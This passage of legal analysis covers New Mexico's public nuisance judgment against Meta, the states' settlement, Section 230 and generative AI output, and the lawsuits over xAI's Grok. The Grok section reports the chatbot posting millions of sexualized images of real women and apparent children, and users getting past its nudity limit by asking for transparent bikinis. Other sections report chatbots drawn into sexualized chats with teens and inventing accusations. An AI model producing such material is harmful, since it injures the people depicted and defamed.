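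His numbers also describe social media as a whole, not Meta alone. On Meta's contribution, the judge relied on Twenge's opinion that its platforms were a substantial factor, and on the educators. The judge added that he would have found a nuisance without the percentages, because features that count popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

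### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Dana Weiner, an expert in child welfare policy, proposed the state's plan for 15 years of prevention, screening and treatment. Biedscheid started from the state's cost estimate but allowed only five years of spending, since a longer program would pay for harms that do not exist yet. He also reduced the amounts to reflect Meta's share of the market.

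| Category | Amount | What he allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million | Clinical and behavioral programs and staff, but no new hospitals or clinics |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | The state's plan, cut for time and market share |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | School lessons, training and media campaigns, mostly in the early years |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million | The state's plan, cut for time and market share |
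| Implementation and evaluation | $9 million | Setting up the program, but not continuous oversight |
| **Total** | **$567 million** | |

If the $3.7 billion were spread evenly over 15 years, five years would cost about $1.2 billion. The fund is less than half of that, so the market share and the smaller cuts must account for the rest of the reduction. But Biedscheid did not state what market share he used or how much each cut was worth, so an appeals court has little to check.

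The reduction also departs from the lead paint case that Biedscheid followed on causation, which required a company to prove its share to avoid paying for everything. He noted that Meta had offered no such proof, but he reduced the amount it owed anyway because he thought that was fair.

Nearly three quarters of the money is for treatment, which could be the fund's weakest point on appeal. New Mexico's nuisance statute allows abatement but does not mention damages, and even the California fund could not pay to treat lead-poisoned children. Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case with an abatement fund, so he relied on California's and on the Fourth Circuit's 2025 opioid ruling, which treated addiction as part of the nuisance to be repaired. An appeals court that sees treatment for children who are already ill as compensation could strike out most of the fund and leave the rest of the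 judgment in place.

### What Meta must change

The conduct terms cover New Mexico accounts on Facebook and Instagram and last five years. An appeal pauses that period if Meta posts a bond. Some of the strictest terms concern contact between adults and children. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult with no connection to the child, and must prevent such adults from messaging minors. It must permanently disable the accounts of adults who sexually exploit children, have a person review reports of exploitation within 48 hours, and check its abuse tips before sending them on.

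For users under 18, Meta must also switch off most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit use of the two platforms to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, so the cap affects only heavy users. Meta must also show teenagers safety information every week, pay for a public education campaign, and publish a compliance report every six months.

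The terms on AI chatbots take up three of 201 paragraphs. An expert on child exploitation had testified that adults and teenagers can draw Meta's chatbots into sexualized conversations. Meta had spent much of the trial showing how teenagers evade its safety tools, and Biedscheid was unimpressed when it then expressed "exasperated surprise" that users did not use the chatbots as instructed. He considered it foreseeable that some people would cause harm by using them maliciously or mischievously. He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

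That finding of foreseeability helps anyone suing an AI company that blames its users. But it comes from one trial judge who considered a small part of the evidence, and he did not discuss whether the First Amendment lets a court restrict what a chatbot writes. The order is also demanding, because Meta must "prohibit and prevent" these conversations, while it only has to make reasonable best efforts to build a model that detects children under 13. Meta can protect teenagers from the chatbots only if it knows which users are teenagers, and Biedscheid called the age-check terms "far from ideal or sufficient."

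The judge had refused to order stricter age checks because federal law restricts collecting data from children under 13, and because he thought strict checks at one company would send children to its competitors. Meta had threatened to leave the state if he ordered age verification, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026).

He also left autoplay, infinite scrolling and the recommendation algorithms alone, although he found that they helped make the platforms very hard for many teenagers to put down. Restricting these features would raise problems under the First Amendment and Section 230 because they determine how users see other people's posts, and Meta's rivals could keep using the same features. He refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. He kept WhatsApp out of the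 order because it does not recommend people or content, and he left encryption on Facebook in place. The order therefore does more to prevent adults from reaching children than to prevent compulsive use, which it mostly addresses through warnings and treatment.

Meta told Source NM that it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take months or years and said he would ask for the money to be paid in the meantime. No appellate ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

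### The other states settle

Twenty days after the judgment, Meta settled with most of the other states. Those states had sued in federal court in Oakland, California, under consumer protection laws and the federal children's privacy law, not for nuisance. A trial there had begun on August 18. The first trial covered four states, which were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026).

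The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion and covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not list New Mexico or Florida among the participating states.

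Only part of the money is guaranteed. According to Fortune (2026), the District of Columbia put that part at $12.1 billion, Connecticut at $12.19 billion, and Meta at $12.7 billion. Meta's figure is probably higher because it starts from an $18 billion total, which matches the main agreement with Texas added. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's rivals. Even the full $17 billion is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Education Week (2026) put at $201 billion, and Meta has ten years to pay.

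The states obtained several things that Biedscheid had declined to order or had not considered:

| | New Mexico's order | The states' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years | Ten years |
| Time limit for users under 18 | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same by default, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
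| Recommendation algorithm | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalized |
| Oversight | Meta's own reports | An independent auditor with wide access, who can take concerns to the attorneys general |

The settlement also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery for users under 18 and requires Meta to respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Critics cited by Calvert objected that some of these changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. They also complained that Meta was paying too little and that better age checks would reduce users' privacy.

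Biedscheid had repeatedly held back because only Meta was before him. The settlement is meant to solve that problem by contract. If rivals accept equivalent limits and make comparable payments, Meta owes the states the conditional money, its daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour, and its night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Tech Policy Press listed the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap. Calvert, who named only Google and TikTok, put the price at about $5.3 billion each.

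Unlike the tobacco settlement with its escrow laws, the Meta settlement imposes nothing on companies that stay out. It does give the attorneys general a financial reason to sue them, because about $5 billion from Meta depends on its rivals joining. Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." Meta does reasonably well either way, since it saves the $5 billion if its rivals refuse and faces less of a competitive disadvantage if they agree. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) observed in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal leaves Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

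Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the conditional payments would ever come due, according to the Daily Journal. She also asked what would happen to teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts, which is a fair question because a parent can lift the limits. She entered the consent judgment the same day because she did not want to prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak."

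### The school districts

The settlement does not release the claims of school districts, about 1,200 of which have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in the coordinated federal proceeding. The first bellwether trial was to be the case of the Breathitt County school district in rural Kentucky, which sought more than $60 million for a 15-year program to counteract the effects of social media on its students. The district settled with all four companies in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and that agreement covers only Breathitt.

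The parties did not disclose the amounts. NE Herald, citing a Bloomberg report, put them at $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok, and a little over $2 million from YouTube. The total is about $27 million, slightly more than the district's annual budget.

The New Mexico judgment came too late to affect the amount of Breathitt's settlement, but it should help the other districts in negotiations. Biedscheid treated disrupted classrooms, the harm a school district can most easily show, as evidence of harm to the public. His ruling does not bind a federal court applying other states' laws, but the districts' lead lawyers welcomed it, according to MLex's *Lawyers for schools, individuals celebrate New Mexico nuisance judgment against Meta* (2026). One of them, Previn Warren, works at Motley Rice, which also represented New Mexico.

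Much larger districts also have pending claims. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that DeKalb County, Georgia, with more than 90,000 students, seeks up to $4.3 billion for future mental health costs, and that Los Angeles and New York City have also sued. The reported settlement with Breathitt, which has about 1,600 students, comes to roughly $17,000 per student. At that rate, the Los Angeles and New York schools, with more than 1.2 million students combined, would collect over $20 billion, more than Meta agreed to pay all the states. The companies are unlikely to pay large districts anything close to that rate, and may have paid Breathitt a premium to avoid a first verdict.

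## Section 230 and content that a model generates

In New Mexico, Meta invoked Section 230, the 1996 law that limits liability for other people's content. Judge Biedscheid rejected that defense, but AI companies facing nuisance and injury claims can raise it too. A company that won on it could end a suit without a trial on public rights or causation. However, a chatbot's answer or a generated picture may not count as other people's content, which would make the defense harder for AI companies to use.

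### The statute and its three-part test

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post. The judge reasoned that Prodigy acted like a publisher because it removed some offensive messages, so a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Subsection (c)(1) removed this penalty for moderating by providing that no provider or user of an interactive computer service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider."

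An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part," a user and a company can both be providers of the same content, and Section 230 then does not protect the company for it. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat a state's nuisance claim as well as a private defamation suit. It does not protect against federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

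The New Mexico First Judicial District Court used a test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information; and
3. someone else provided that information.

A hosted chatbot easily counts as an interactive computer service, since many people connect to the company's servers. A company that only publishes a model's weights has a weaker argument that it provides such a service, because the model runs on somebody else's computer. Most of the Section 230 dispute over generative AI is about who provided the information.

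### Roommates.com and material contribution

The leading case on when a website helps develop its users' content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Before users could search, the site made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and then asked for their preferences on the same subjects. Fair housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination. The court held that the site had helped develop the answers, and so lost Section 230 protection for them, because it required them, limited them to a fixed menu and used them to hide listings. The site kept its protection for an "Additional Comments" box in which users could type whatever they liked, even if it was discriminatory.

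Under the court's rule, a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the court's example, an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's defamatory post is still protected, but an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork loses protection, because the edit creates the libel. The court also protected neutral tools, such as a search engine that someone uses to look for a roommate of a particular race.

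Roommates.com ultimately won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate. Overcoming Section 230 only allows a claim to continue, as later plaintiffs have also found.

### Whose content is a model's answer?

One argument for immunity is that a model produces nothing until a user asks. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the request has an unlawful purpose. A company can also describe the output as a rearrangement of its training data, which came from other people. The practical argument is that AI companies cannot check every answer, just as hosts could not check every post in 1996. A company that fears a lawsuit over each answer may make its model refuse to discuss living people or medical problems.

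The argument against immunity is that the model composes the answer. A user who asks for a short biography of a neighbor has not supplied the false burglary conviction that appears in it. The training data argument is too broad, since a journalist also learns to write from other people's work and is still the author of the article. A comment box is neutral because it leaves the user's words unchanged, while a model that turns ten words into a page has added nearly all of it. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, who coauthored Section 230 as a member of Congress, as saying that the law "will not be a defense" for illegal content that ChatGPT creates. His view does not bind a court, but it is consistent with the definition's text.

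In an early analysis, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley found that whether Section 230 protects a model's output depends on how the system works. A system that retrieves and quotes web pages is closer to a search engine than one that writes freely. They opposed blanket immunity for AI, but asked courts to consider which designs a ruling would reward. If only quotation is protected, for instance, companies have a reason to build models that copy, even where a careful paraphrase would be more useful.

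### A ruling on generated advertisements

A federal court in California has ruled on how Section 230 applies to a generative model's own output, though only at an early stage and only about advertisements. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* said they lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme they had seen advertised on Facebook and Instagram. In such schemes, promoters talk up a stock and then sell their own shares. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images from an advertiser's pitch.

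On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case against Meta under Section 230. Meta had argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the offending content, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without the scammers' "inspiration." But he considered the language "still the creation of Meta," according to the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Because Seeborg had to assume the allegations were true on a motion to dismiss, he did not find that Meta's AI had written any particular falsehood.

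Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a suit by an Australian billionaire whose face appeared in fraudulent cryptocurrency ads. The judge in that case had allowed claims that Meta's tools optimized the ads' appearance. Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* called the ruling "surprising and troubling." It took a broader view of material contribution than was needed to decide *Bouck*.

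On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Section 230 applied because the scammers alone had written the lie. In 2024 the same federal district court had let X, formerly Twitter, keep its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts, a decision that Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts with *Bouck*. Software that sorts or removes other people's posts has therefore fared better than software that writes. Baran and colleagues think the logic that protects amplification should also protect generation, but Advantage+ allegedly wrote new sentences rather than just passing along the scammers' own.

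The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway on June 11. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with a stock purchase, and a 1998 federal law bars most such class actions under state law. Another judge in the same district dismissed two related cases for that reason in July. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases face a similar problem, because if they argue that the words belong to the company, the company can raise a First Amendment defense.

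Another of Seeborg's remarks could matter to a nuisance case. Meta said it had not known about the fraud because software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this argument "confounding," since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that the judge dealt only superficially with when a machine can be said to know something. If other courts agree with Seeborg, an AI company could not argue that it lacked the actual knowledge California requires just because an automated filter did its safety checks.

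### Five outputs

If a chatbot searches the web and repeats a defamatory paragraph word for word, the site's author provided the information, so Section 230 probably protects the chatbot's maker, as it protects a search engine that displays an excerpt. The protection is less certain if the model leaves out a sentence and the omission changes the meaning, as deleting the word "not" would. A model can also reproduce text from its training data without a link, and the company would then have to show where the words came from.

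An AI summary of search results can repeat a source's falsehood or add one of its own, and the company has a good Section 230 defense only when the falsehood came from the source. According to Techdirt, a German court considered an added falsehood in 2026. Google's AI Overview, which appears above its search results, had confused two Munich publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. None of the pages it cited contained that claim. The court treated the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Germany has no Section 230, and an American judge would probably examine only the false sentence rather than the whole overview. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses cases in which users of X ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The same approach would suit those cases, because X hosts the post but Grok writes the answer.

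The case for immunity is weakest when a model invents an accusation, because no one else provided the content. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the defense that a model only remixes its training data should fail if the false statement never appeared in that data. In *Starbuck v. Google*, a conservative activist alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and argued for his execution. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit continue on July 24, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions about AI for later. The article mentions no ruling on Section 230.

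Suppose that a student uploads a picture of a classmate and asks the model to remove her clothes. The student supplied the face and the idea, but the model drew the naked body that makes the picture unlawful. Cropping or brightening the photograph would have been a minor edit, like correcting spelling. The statutory test is only whether the company was responsible "in part" for creating the picture, even if the student is morally the real wrongdoer.

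The model supplies even more of the content when it generates an image from a text prompt alone. The company might say that its model learned the person's face from other people's photographs, but if those photographs were not nude, the model added the nudity. The company's Section 230 defense is stronger if the user dictated the unlawful part. For example, if a user asks for an image of a billboard with a particular false accusation painted on it, the model copies the accusation much as a comment box would.

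Section 230 still protects a site that only hosts such pictures. Judge John Mendez relied on it when he ruled for X against a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Plaintiffs therefore do better to sue over making an image than over hosting it, even when one corporate group does both. The first ruling on images may come in a suit that three Tennessee teenagers filed in March 2026 against xAI, Grok's developer. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230's limits.

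### Claims about design

Plaintiffs can also argue that their claim does not treat the company as a publisher, even if the harmful content came from someone else. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died in a high-speed car crash, and one of them had used a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed on a picture. Their parents alleged that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with editing users' posts.

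The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves. The court let some of her mother's claims proceed because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own expression. *Anderson* is hard to reconcile with *Suddeth*, since its reasoning would make almost any recommendation the platform's own content.

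In 2025, the Supreme Court of Nevada took the more cautious approach of *Lemmon* and let the state sue TikTok over features that allegedly kept children on the app, because the claim rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app, which TikTok could meet without removing any videos. The court applied the same reasoning to Meta in April 2026, as Meta's *Application for Extension of Time to File Cert Pet* (2026) acknowledges. Massachusetts' highest court did the same that month in a case that includes a public nuisance claim, as Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports.

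Judge Biedscheid found no binding authority on similar facts, so he relied on *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and the Nevada TikTok ruling. He concluded that New Mexico was suing over Meta's features, not third-party content. His explanation is brief for a case in which much of the harm, including bullying and sextortion, came through messages that other people wrote. He was more careful about the remedy, and Section 230 was one reason he did not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms.

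Other courts have refused to let plaintiffs recast complaints about content as complaints about design. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the plaintiff alleged that he joined Grindr, a dating app, at 15 by claiming to be an adult, and that four men he met there raped him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his negligence and product liability claims because Grindr could have met the alleged duties only by policing what users posted and whom they met. His lawyers asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether Section 230 protects an app's own conduct in designing and marketing a defective product (Goldberg, Leeds and colleagues, 2025, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court declined the case in October 2025 (Mealey's, 2025, *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Grindr User's Claims Of 'Wrong' Ruling*).

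In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reached a similar result after a racist gunman killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. Victims' families alleged that addictive design had drawn him toward extremist material, but the court held that Section 230 applied.

These cases are easier to reconcile if one asks what the company would have had to change. Snap could remove a speed filter without changing anyone's message, while Grindr would have had to decide which users could find one another. Courts have not applied this distinction consistently. In the federal social media litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California considered the platforms' features one at a time. She let claims over weak parental controls and age checks continue, but barred claims over endless feeds and over recommending children's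 accounts to adults. Biedscheid later forbade Meta to make those same recommendations.

The *Grindr* ruling helps AI companies less than it helps platforms, because Grindr carried messages between people, whereas a chatbot's maker supplies one side of the conversation. A family could also sue over a missing age check or a chatbot's failure to end a conversation about suicide, and the company could fix either without suppressing anything another user wrote.

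Meta and TikTok appealed immediately after a federal judge refused to dismiss some claims under Section 230. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeals for lack of jurisdiction in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) wrote that the law "merely provides a defense to liability" and gives no immunity from suit, as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that loses an early motion must therefore usually go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision misguided in Cope (2026), *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, because small services as well as large ones will have to pay for lengthy cases. The expense also gives an AI company sued in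 California a reason to settle before any appeals court decides whether Section 230 covers its model's output.

In August 2026, Meta asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 230 bars design claims like Nevada's (Mosier, Burchard and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Even if Meta won completely, the ruling would not settle who provides a generative model's output.

### Bills in Congress

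Congress could settle the matter, but it had enacted none of the following proposals by early December 2026. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023. The bill, which expired with that Congress, would have excluded claims based on generative AI from Section 230 (Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would repeal Section 230 entirely after two years (Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*). Repeal would hurt companies that host users' posts more than companies that generate content, which may have little protection to lose.

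Other bills would create liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A plaintiff would still have to prove proximate cause, but a violation of a safety law would count as a defect. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, and PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, lists no votes on it. The act could weaken nuisance claims against AI companies in Ohio, where state law abolishes nuisance claims over products. The companies would cite the federal label as proof that their models are products, though Ohio's own definition would decide the question.

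The GUARD Act has advanced further. The bill would make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or to solicit them to harm themselves, and it would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). A state suing for nuisance could use a violation of the act to show unreasonable conduct, as New Mexico did with its consumer protection verdict.

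Several proposals would instead override state AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which they had not yet formally introduced when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would displace state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on using or deploying them. In February the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned senators in its *Senate Letter On Section 230 Anniversary Oppose AI Law Preemption* (2026) that broad preemption would repeat the mistakes of Section 230.

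### What an override would do to nuisance suits

The effect on a state nuisance claim would depend on whether the override reached judge-made law as well as statutes. Rose Cipollone's tobacco case shows how much the wording matters. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that a 1965 cigarette labeling law, which barred states from mandating different warnings, did not block injury suits. A 1969 revision barred any "requirement or prohibition" under state law, and the Court held that this blocked some failure-to-warn claims, because a damages award can also impose a requirement.

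Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, the parties would dispute where development ends and deployment begins. An attorney general who objected that a company had trained its image model on pornography would be attacking development, while one who objected to missing filters, weak age checks or ignored complaints would have a good argument that the claim concerned deployment. Even in a deployment case, an order to retrain the model would look like state regulation of its development. Companies would also argue that a model's refusals are part of its training. A careful attorney general would therefore ask for changes to the service and money for abatement.

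Blackburn's draft would leave more room for nuisance suits. It would preserve "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. An exception like that would protect an old nuisance doctrine better than it would protect a new statute written for AI companies. The opposite was true in the gun cases, where New York's law survived the 2005 act because it expressly regulated firearms.

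To end nuisance suits against AI companies altogether, lawmakers would have to bar abatement orders as well as damages, as Congress did for gun makers. Lawmakers could instead leave the claims in place and let the federal government take them over. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, federal officials could freeze and override a state's suit against a noncompliant AI company by filing their own (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). If that power extended to nuisance suits, a state could lose control of a case just before trial, after years of preparation.

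## The suits over sexualized images made by Grok

In early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted thousands of sexualized pictures of real people an hour on the social network X. It posted them publicly from its own account, so researchers could count them and the women pictured could see where they came from. This is the clearest case so far of a generative model producing apparently unlawful material in bulk. At least eight lawsuits against xAI have followed, and at least three include a public nuisance claim.

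### Eleven days of pictures

Musk's xAI owns X, and in February 2026 he merged both into his rocket company, SpaceX. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026), filed on behalf of a South Carolina woman, xAI opened image editing on X to all users on December 24, 2025. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and type an instruction such as "Remove her clothes," and Grok would publicly post the altered photo underneath. The woman alleges that she posted a picture of herself fully clothed on January 2, that she woke the next day to find Grok had edited it to show her in a bikini, and that X took three days to remove the edited picture.

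On December 31 Musk had Grok make an image of him in a bikini, and requests for similar images of women and children multiplied. Grok was not supposed to produce full nudity on X, so users asked for transparent bikinis or ones made of dental floss. *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026), a separate filing for three Tennessee girls, alleges that on January 1 a member of xAI's technical staff answered a user who had pointed out that Grok would put children in bikinis. xAI did not restrict the feature until January 8. That week's delay could matter in California, where the lead paint ruling made liability depend on what a company actually knew.

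The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued over earlier research. The group used a statistical model to classify a random sample of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. From that sample it estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualized images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million among 4.4 million posted over nine days. The researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed 24 hours of Grok's output on January 5 and 6 and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

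The estimates work out to about 11,400, 8,300 and 6,700 images an hour. They cover different days and define the images differently, but even the lowest comes to about 160,000 a day. They don't measure how many images were illegal, since a picture of an adult woman in a bikini can count as sexualized without breaking any criminal law.

On January 8 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Oh's count then fell by more than three quarters, to about 1,500 an hour. Some of the demand may have moved to the separate Grok app, where plaintiffs allege people could still make the pictures for free and then post them on X. On January 15 xAI announced that in some places Grok would stop editing photos of real people into revealing poses. Rios alleges that this changed nothing in the United States.

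The paywall also gave plaintiffs some of their best evidence of intent. When a nonsubscriber asked Grok to undress someone, the automatic reply allegedly said that subscribers could use the feature and linked to a purchase page. In the Mexico gun case, the Supreme Court refused to treat a company as an accomplice to its customers' crimes when it sold to everyone on the same terms. Offering a subscription in direct reply to a request to undress someone is closer to what the mail-order pharmacy did when it pushed morphine on a corrupt doctor. xAI can answer that nonsubscribers got the same message when they asked for any picture.

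### The suits and their status

| Plaintiff | Filed | Main claims | Nuisance claim | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, for a proposed class | January 2026, federal court in San José, California | Defective product, negligence, misuse of likeness, defamation | Yes | In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Ashley St. Clair | January 2026, New York | Defective design | Yes | Moved to federal court; xAI sued her in Texas |
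| Tennessee girls, for a proposed class | March 2026, federal court in San José | Federal child pornography law, defective product, negligence | Yes | Amended in July; the plaintiffs are now five children |
| City of Baltimore | March 2026, Maryland state court | City consumer protection ordinance | No | No reported ruling |
| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh | November 2026, federal court in Northern California | State law on sexual deepfakes, defective product, negligence | No | Newly filed |

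Two Arkansas families sued in July over pictures of their daughters under 15, and a British member of Parliament who had criticized Musk sued over pictures of herself. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists these cases and notes that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. As of early December 2026, news reports showed no ruling on the merits in any Grok suit.

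The parties to the January class action have mostly fought over where and when it should be heard. X's terms of service have required users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted this by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which screens each of them saw, and that one had opened his account in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father, who has since been arrested, used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child. xAI wanted the civil case to wait for related criminal proceedings.

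Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. A transfer could have hurt the nuisance claim in particular, because a Texas court might have applied Texas law. In 1997, a federal judge applying that law dismissed the state's own nuisance claim against the tobacco companies.

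St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has said that Musk is the father of her child, asked for a court order to stop Grok from making more pictures of her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, who also represented the plaintiff in the Grindr case, argues that Section 230 does not apply because whatever Grok generates and publishes is xAI's own creation.

In the Tennessee case, a man one of the girls trusted allegedly made nude pictures from a homecoming photo, a yearbook portrait and images on social media. He put files on at least 18 other girls, with their first names and the name of their school, in an online chat server, and traded some of the pictures for sexual material showing other minors. Police arrested him in late December 2025. Investigators told one girl's mother that he had used another company's phone app, which relied on xAI's technology. He had not used X or Grok's own app.

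Because the girls were minors in the photographs, they can sue under a federal law that lets victims of child pornography claim $150,000 each without proving the size of their losses. Martin and colleagues estimate that the class has at least thousands of members, and every thousand could claim $150 million. The nuisance claim, the last of thirteen in the complaint, is minor by comparison.

### Why Baltimore used a consumer ordinance

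Baltimore is the only government in the table. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) relies on an ordinance against unfair and deceptive business practices, not on nuisance law. It alleges that X told its users it banned nonconsensual sexual content and that xAI's policies forbade sexualized pictures of real people, while Grok was making and posting such pictures. The city wants a penalty for each violation, an order to stop, restitution and the companies' profits.

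Maryland cities had good reason to avoid nuisance claims. The state's high court rejected Anne Arundel County's opioid nuisance claim the month Baltimore sued xAI and threw out Baltimore's opioid verdict a month later. Under the ordinance, the city does not have to identify a public right or show that xAI's conduct interfered with one. Section 230 is also less of a threat, because the claim rests on what the companies promised, not only on what Grok's users asked for.

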